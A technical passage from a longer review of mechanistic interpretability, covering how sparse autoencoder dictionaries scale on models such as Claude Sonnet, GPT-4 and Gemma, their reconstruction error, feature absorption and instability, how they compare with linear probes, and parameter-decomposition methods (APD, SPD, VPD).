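Another entry responded to errors in code. It was active on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Experiments like this are better evidence than labels because they show that the entry affects the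 model as its description suggests.

These examples were hand-picked, but the results from random samples were also encouraging. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random dictionary features and 100 random neurons, then tried to predict their activations from the explanations. It did significantly better on the features. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the dictionary was not just reproducing individual neurons.

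Names taken from the strongest activations can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the feature activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions, and argued that strong activations matter most for behaviour. Even so, someone who sees the feature's name beside a weak activation will usually draw the wrong conclusion.

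### How much the Sonnet dictionaries missed

Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. They took 100 to 200 words from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked how a word's frequency in text related to whether each dictionary had a feature for it. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a word once the word's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live entries. For a dictionary with 12 million live entries, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

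This result lets researchers predict what a larger dictionary will add. A dictionary should need about a billion live entries to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several broader entries together can still identify a rare concept that has no entry of its own. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" are enough to pick out New York City. Some of the new entries in a larger dictionary are finer versions of old ones rather than new concepts.

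The researchers had no estimate of how many features Sonnet's middle layer contained. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. They called this untenable and said the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

### GPT-4 and the cost of one layer

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the entries died in some of their tests. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second training objective that used dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both changes, only 7 percent of the 16 million entries were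 dead, a much smaller share than Anthropic had.

Larger dictionaries also did better on most of OpenAI's measures of quality. One measure was how well the best single entry could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language, and scores generally rose with dictionary size. However, a large fraction of randomly chosen activations still did not fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

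The parameter count alone shows why this takes so much compute. For a residual stream of width 4,096 and a dictionary of 16 million entries, the encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 16 million weights, or about 65.5 billion. That makes about 131 billion parameters for one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of this width, has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Dictionaries of this size for every layer would have about 4.2 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the model.

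A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, training all 32 dictionaries, with 16 million entries each, on 40 billion tokens each would take about $10^{24}$ operations without exploiting sparsity. Training Llama on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Dictionaries of this size could therefore take more computation to train than the model did, and the Sonnet results suggest that 16 million entries is still far too few.

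Going from 12 million live entries to a billion is an 83-fold increase. If training data has to grow in proportion, as Templeton and colleagues expected, compute grows with the square of the number of entries, or about 7,000-fold. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for a GPT-4 dictionary grew more slowly, roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65. At that rate, compute would still grow about 1,500-fold, and they expected this favourable trend to break down eventually.

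Better engineering can reduce some of the compute and storage needed to train large dictionaries. Researchers have since built dictionaries out of many smaller ones, using a routing network to send each activation to one of them, and reached a lower error for the same training compute. Storage is also less of an obstacle than it was when Anthropic had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that fresh activations soon stop helping, and that training repeatedly on a much smaller stored set preserves both reconstruction and interpretability. They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with several kinds of dictionary.

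### Why a small-looking error can be large

To see what a dictionary loses, researchers replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run. The next-token predictions get worse, and the loss rises. Many papers then report the "loss recovered", which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define in this way:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{dictionary}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

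Here $L_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are all zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the denominator is very large and almost any reconstruction scores well. For example, if a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 with the dictionary and to 12 with zeroing, the dictionary has recovered 98 percent of the loss.

A more informative method asks how much less compute would have produced an equally bad model. Suppose that the reducible loss, the part that better training could still remove, falls as compute to the power −0.05. If the dictionary raises the reducible loss from $L$ to $L'$, the share of the training compute that remains is

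$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{-1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L'}{L}\right)^{-20}$$

A 10 percent rise in reducible loss is equivalent to training with $1.1^{-20}$, or about 15 percent, of the compute. A 1 percent rise leaves 82 percent, and a 20 percent rise leaves less than 3 percent. In the example, the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, which is a 10 percent rise if all of the loss is reducible and a 20 percent rise in the reducible part if half of the loss reflects the unpredictability of text. So although the dictionary recovered 98 percent of the loss, using it is equivalent to losing between 85 and 97 percent of the training compute.

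Gao and colleagues reported that their GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but with the dictionary in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. They preferred the compute comparison because even a very poor explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that OpenAI's 10 percent was about as good as dictionaries got at the time. Bushnaq knew of no better result, guessed that most dictionaries kept 1 to 10 percent, or less, and would have been surprised by 50 percent on any model that was not tiny. These are guesses because few papers report enough to make the conversion. They also cover only one dictionary at one layer, and tracing a computation requires inserting several, which could make the damage worse.

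A 90 percent loss of compute can't be read as the share of features lost. Most tokens are fairly easy to predict, so a model's loss could rise only slightly even if it lost most of its specialised knowledge. Other researchers replied to Bushnaq that the right scaling curve is hard to find and that a dictionary can be useful despite a large loss. That is fair if the goal is to find a particular feature, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a faithful account of the whole model.

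### What larger dictionaries fail to reconstruct

Larger dictionaries should recover the missing compute if it reflects only missing entries. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling laws fit much better with a constant term, which represents error that would remain however large the dictionary grew. With 32 active entries per token, their formula for GPT-4 gives an unexplained share of about $0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. The constant surprised them, and they suggested that some of the activations might have a different structure or none at all.

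In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the dictionaries leave unexplained. They used public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but most of their scaling results come from Gemma. For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 60 active entries per token, they fitted an unexplained share of $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. The table applies both formulas to the same dictionary sizes.

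| Entries | GPT-4, 32 active | Gemma 2 9B, about 60 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| about 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| unlimited | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The models, layers and sparsity differ, so only the shapes of the two columns can be compared. The Gemma dictionaries stopped at about a million entries, and everything below that row is extrapolated. The Gemma column has nearly reached its floor by that row, and another thousandfold increase in dictionary size would reduce the unexplained share by only about three percentage points.

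Engels and colleagues also split a dictionary's error into two parts. They fitted the linear map that best predicts the error from the original activation, and called the part it predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If a dictionary only lacks some entries, its error is a sum of missing features, and a linear map should recover much of that sum. Longer dictionaries reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, at about 12.2% of the variance in the Gemma example.

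At a million entries, the unexplained 0.22 consists of 0.12 of nonlinear error, about 0.06 of linear error that, according to the fit, would remain however large the dictionary is, and about 0.03 that more entries would remove, which is only about 15 percent of the unexplained total.

Further tests suggested that the nonlinear part of the error is different from the linear part. The researchers trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary for nonlinear error left 59 percent of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear one, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Small and large dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly, which would be unexpected if the additional entries in large dictionaries were steadily filling in what the small ones missed.

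To test whether the error is just noise that later layers don't use, Engels and colleagues added each part of it back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so later layers do use the nonlinear part.

They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error. A slower but more accurate way of choosing the active entries reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Dictionaries for the attention, feed-forward and residual outputs just before the layer predicted only 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error, which suggests that part of the missing structure comes from how earlier layers combine. The paper concludes that there is room to make dictionaries "better, not just bigger".

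### Steady progress or a ceiling

Scaling worked well for finding individual concepts. Larger dictionaries contained rarer concepts at a predictable rate, and nothing in the Sonnet or GPT-4 results suggests that this stops at some size. Better training also fixed most of the dead entries within a month of Anthropic's report. Someone looking for features of deception or faulty code can reasonably expect to find more of them in a larger dictionary, though it would be expensive to train.

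Reconstruction error looks much more like a limit, though a less firm one than the formulas suggest. OpenAI's separate fit against compute puts the error floor at only 0.09, so its level is very uncertain. In some other Gemma layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. Allowing more active entries also lowers the floor. By OpenAI's formula, going from 32 to 128 active entries per token lowers it from about 0.20 to 0.18, but makes the description of each token four times as long. A network built entirely from sparse, separate directions should not require this trade-off between accuracy and short descriptions, so the results are moderately strong evidence that dictionary features are not a complete set of units.

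Reconstruction error alone is a poor measure of a dictionary's success. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that a dictionary can reach almost zero error without recovering a single true feature. *SAEBench* (2025) evaluated more than 200 dictionaries on concept detection, interpretability, reconstruction and how well they separate different features. Many trends did not show up in the usual measures. Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, looked worse on those measures but did well at detecting and separating concepts.

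Sonnet 3 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but researchers still use dictionaries on their successors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as a valuable tool for investigating worrying behaviour and mentions their use in the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6. A larger dictionary would not ease the difficulty that *Circuits Updates* describes, which is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

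Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the residual stream over each whole turn of a conversation and trained a dictionary on the averages. In one test case, the model wrongly answered 95 to a puzzle asking for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Anthropic reports that a Claude model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the averaged features and 95 percent with the ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words and phrases.

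## Whether dictionary features are the network's own parts

A dictionary can contain thousands of sensible-looking entries even if the network doesn't compute with them. Researchers have no list of the true features to compare against, so they rely on indirect tests. They check whether another training run finds the same entry, whether the entry splits into several as the dictionary grows, and whether it helps with tasks that depend on its concept, such as recognising harmful requests.

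### Splitting and absorption

A single feature often splits into several more specific dictionary entries. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for the first layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B had one entry for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They considered this split fairly harmless because an analyst can find both entries and use them together.

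They also found a more serious problem, which they named feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a network that represents both the word and its first letter has both features present whenever the word appears.

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1). The word "snake" then gives the activation vector (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can rebuild both vectors exactly:

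| Dictionary | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Activations on "snake" | Activations on "short" | Total on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to the total, so it is 29 percent lower on "short" with the absorbing dictionary. Training therefore favours that dictionary, even though its "starts with S" entry does not activate on a word that starts with S. An encoder can easily produce this pattern by computing entry 1 as the dot product with (1, −1), which gives 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The top-k method creates the same incentive. If only one entry may be active, the separate dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 on "short", while the absorbing one leaves none.

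Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four features and a dictionary of four entries. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the general feature's entry stopped responding to inputs that contained the specific feature, and the specific feature's entry pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

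They then gave Gemma prompts that asked for a word's first letter. A dictionary of about 16,000 entries at layer 3 had an entry that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A different entry, active on variants of "short", supplied the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the first entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating it had a far larger effect on Gemma's choice of letter than ablating any other entry. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

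Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several entries share the absorbed feature or the main entry is still weakly active. Adjusting the sparsity did not solve the problem. The first-letter entries missed many words in sparser dictionaries and responded to too many wrong words in less sparse ones, and none did as well as a linear probe.

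First letters don't matter much for safety, but an entry for deception could have the same kind of gaps. Researchers who label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it won't see the texts where it should have activated but didn't.

### Comparing small dictionaries with large ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries contain a unique and complete set of indivisible units, which they called canonical units. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on the residual stream at one layer of GPT-2 small, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

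For each entry in the larger of two dictionaries, the researchers found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the entry to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. An entry for the phrase "make sure" was one example. If the similarity was higher, adding the entry usually increased the error because the combined dictionary counted the same thing twice, so the researchers swapped these entries in for their counterparts instead.

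In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768. Adding those 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent, roughly half the difference in error between the two. By adding and swapping entries, the researchers could move gradually from 768 entries to 12,288.

The new entries fit the view that larger dictionaries simply find more features. The swapped ones are harder to reconcile with it, because some of them resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate what may be happening. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with two active entries. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and describe the same shape with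 one. The larger dictionary is sparser because its entries are combinations, but it contains no new information about colours or shapes.

To test this, they took the 49,152 directions in one of their larger dictionaries and trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 entries, to rebuild them. Each direction became a sum of about four parts. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke up into parts for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, space and words starting with a capital E. Given a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right description out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The parts closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

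The decomposition explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and it does not show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from these parts when it processes text. But a small dictionary describes Einstein with several general entries and a large one with a single specific entry, and neither the network nor the reconstruction error determines which description is right. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. The dictionaries they tested were much smaller than the Sonnet ones, but nothing in their results suggests that the entries stop changing as dictionaries grow.

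### Repeating the training run

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries that differed only in their random starting values. They trained both on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

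By this measure the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their entries. Dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but they were not just noise, since many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words. So a single run misses features that another run would have found.

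Leask and colleagues got a much better result, with 94 percent of entries matching between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Much of the difference probably comes from their use of the older sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than top-k. Their dictionaries were also mostly smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that a larger dictionary or more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. This counts against the second diagnosis more directly than reconstruction error does, because a bigger dictionary here makes the choice of units more arbitrary.

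Tang and colleagues explain mathematically why training runs reach different solutions. For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has two entries, only one of which may be active at a time. Training may reach a point where entry 1 responds to either feature and always outputs (½, ½), while entry 2 never activates. The squared error is then ½ for each feature. A perfect dictionary exists, but training can get stuck at this point because no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces the error. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every grouping of features under shared entries that an encoder can produce, and that absorption is one of the possible groupings when concepts form a hierarchy.

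Their proofs assume that the network represents sparse features as directions. True features could therefore exist even if training with different random seeds produces different dictionaries, because the training method may not find them reliably.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) makes the instability look less damaging. It estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in another run, across several models, layers and dictionary types. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

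In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs could find the same subspace but different entries within it. If a network represents something as a position in a plane, for example, any two axes in the plane will describe it. One run may learn one pair and the next a rotated pair, so no entries match even though both runs have found the same plane. Dictionaries can therefore detect real structure even when their entries differ between runs, but in such cases the structure is the plane, and no single entry corresponds to it.

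### Random networks and random dictionaries

An interpretable entry need not reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled entry, then judged from the description whether marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry.

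Descriptions of entries from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. A control in which every token received fresh random noise scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself is made of sparse, meaningful pieces, and that even a random network may preserve much of this structure.

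They did find one clear difference. In the trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, most entries responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Training therefore adds something that dictionaries pick up, but the usual interpretability score doesn't measure it. The blind ratings and automatic scores that made dictionaries look much better than neurons are weaker evidence than they seemed, because a dictionary that only described the text well would also score highly.

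In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse by fitting partly random dictionaries to a trained network, Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they fixed every entry's direction at random and trained only the other parameters. In another, they fixed the encoder, which largely determines which inputs activate each entry. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

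The soft-frozen dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent, and their entries scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. They did equally well in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests, however, because its entries can still learn a great deal. An entry with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The versions with truly fixed parts did clearly worse on most measures. They explained only 58 to 60 percent of the variance and scored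 about 0.6 on fact editing, where trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74.

The exception was detecting a concept from the single best entry, where a dictionary with completely random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a trained one. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates dictionaries, and the evidence supports little more than that.

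### Dictionaries against simpler methods

If dictionary features are the network's own concepts, they should detect those concepts well in unfamiliar situations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on harmful requests. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they had expected a classifier built on a few dictionary features to ignore accidental patterns that would mislead an ordinary linear probe.

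The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some prompts were harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

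The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the original probe on unfamiliar prompts, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

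However, the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept or a simple combination of concepts, in which case a perfect dictionary would not have an entry for it either. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that an ideal dictionary should beat a probe at detecting it. They put more weight on the lack of clear successes elsewhere, and moved on to other research.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for such successes across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, concentrating on difficult conditions where dictionaries might have an advantage. Dictionary-based probes sometimes won on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance. In a post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough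 baseline. Some earlier positive results, such as using dictionary features to remove bias from a classifier, had each come from a single case.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, they took 500 concepts from the labels of entries in public dictionaries and had GPT-4o-mini write examples with and without each concept. For steering, a language model gave each response 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that failed to express the concept scored zero however fluent it was.

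Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Dictionaries were not competitive at either task. Since the concepts came from the dictionaries' own labels, each should have had a matching entry, though the researchers could have used the wrong entry if its label was wrong.

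The labels do seem to have been a large part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen used a supervised procedure to choose and label the entries, and dictionary steering came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This is the best recent result for dictionaries on such a benchmark, and it shows that they contained useful steering directions that the AxBench tests had missed. But because the procedure needs supervision, Geiger's objection to dictionaries applies to steering too.

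### Whether the replies hold up

Defenders of dictionaries can reply, with some support, that these are faults of early training methods. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka dictionaries had made substantial progress on absorption and on entries that merge several concepts. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some entries to known directions. On artificial data, anchoring raised top-k dictionaries' recovery of the remaining features from 85 to 88 percent. The gain was much larger on activations from CLIP, an image model, but the "true" features in that test were only averages over labelled classes of pictures. Anchoring also requires the researcher to know some of the features beforehand.

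Success on artificial data depends heavily on how the data is set up. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered 84 percent of them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and made some far rarer than others. Matryoshka and two other leading types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these, nearly all among the most frequent, although they explained 71 percent of the variance. Top-k dictionaries did best, recovering 43 percent. Nobody knows which setup is closer to a real language model. Better training clearly helps, but so far it hasn't removed the incentive to merge features that occur together, because a dictionary trained for sparsity still scores better when it merges them.

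Others value dictionaries mainly as a way to discover things nobody was looking for. A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect, while a dictionary offers a list to browse. The DeepMind team found that one highly predictive entry responded to question marks. Only their harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They removed such differences before running the main comparison, which made the probe look better than it otherwise would have. Kantamneni and Engels made similar discoveries by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so dictionaries aren't the only way to do this. Still, this reply holds up better against the evidence than the first, because someone who finds a question-mark entry can check the dataset directly, whether or not another training run would have found the same entry.

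There may also be no single correct decomposition, or researchers may be able to manage without one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against the units at neighbouring levels. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. If the stable facts about a network are at the level of algorithms, two dictionaries could have different entries and still lead to the same explanation. However, researchers would have to show this for each explanation, and agreement between seeds on individual features or subspaces doesn't establish it.

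How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for the cause of one strange answer can use any decomposition that leads to a testable guess. But Elhage and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone. A dictionary whose features change between training runs is not enough for that, because a circuit for deception might depend on a feature that only another run found.

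## Units taken from the weights

A dictionary entry for Italian cities shows that a model represents them at some point in the network, but not which weights produced that representation or how later layers use it. Some researchers therefore look for the network's parts in its weights.

Describing a network's weights neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, consider the description needlessly long and its parts polysemantic. They write all the weights as one long vector and look for parts that are vectors of the same length. A part can span neurons, attention heads and layers. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers and still be a single vector. Removing that vector from the weights should change the output on inputs where the model uses this knowledge, and on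 no others.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that satisfy three conditions. They must add up to the original weights $\theta^*$, few of them may be needed on any one input, and each must be simple. The training objective has a term for each condition:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

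$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output on input $x$, then sums the top $k$ components to get a reduced set of weights, $\kappa(x)$. The term $D$ measures how far the reduced network's output is from the original's.

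The third term uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The singular values $\lambda$ are the strengths of these pieces in layer $l$ of component $c$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is among the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. With $p$ below 1, the penalty is smaller for a few strong pieces than for many weak ones. Without this term, the whole network could count as a single component.

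### A toy network with known mechanisms

The pentagon network from "Toy Models of Superposition", which stores five features in two dimensions, makes a good test because its true parts are fairly obvious. Its weight matrix has one column per feature:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0 & 0.951 & 0.588 & -0.588 & -0.951 \end{pmatrix}$$

The natural component for feature A keeps the first column and sets the other four to zero. The five components made this way each have rank one and add up to $W$. If only A is active, A's component alone gives a readout of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the bias of −0.309 turns this into 0.691 for A and zero for the rest. The full network gives the same output. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find these five components, because they return at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

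APD found all five. The columns of its components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11 percent too short. In a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the columns were about 6 percent too short.

Interference between features may explain the missing length. When A and C are active together and B is absent from the input, the full network wrongly outputs 0.309 for B. The components for A and C alone output nothing for B, so reproducing the error also requires B's component. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component learns a little of the others' mechanisms during training to reproduce such errors.

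Another test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were split between two layers. APD was also hard to tune. The pentagon network needed a change to how APD estimated importance, and that change did not help in other networks.

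### Cheaper components and random ablation

APD cannot work on a language model because every component has as many weights as the network. Ten thousand components for a model with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. APD also requires the researcher to choose $k$ in advance, and it relies on gradients, which often predict the effect of removing a component poorly.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

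In place of a fixed $k$, SPD trains small networks to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength, and one with importance 0 can end up at any strength. Training requires the masked network to give the original output, and a penalty keeps the importances low. The only way to satisfy both is to give high importance to the subcomponents the network needs on that input and low importance to the rest.

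Giving the unimportant components random strengths is a stricter test than switching them all off at once. Suppose one component adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would wrongly pass as unnecessary under the simpler test. With random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they add 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 to the score, which reveals the error. The same test rules out a decomposition that memorises the data with one component per input, because the supposedly unused components would be partly on and spoil the output.

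SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks without the shrinkage. It also succeeded on two harder networks that APD couldn't handle.

### A whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Random masks were too lenient at this scale because they rarely hit the worst combinations. The new method, VPD, therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging masks, though the adversary can weaken only subcomponents marked as unimportant.

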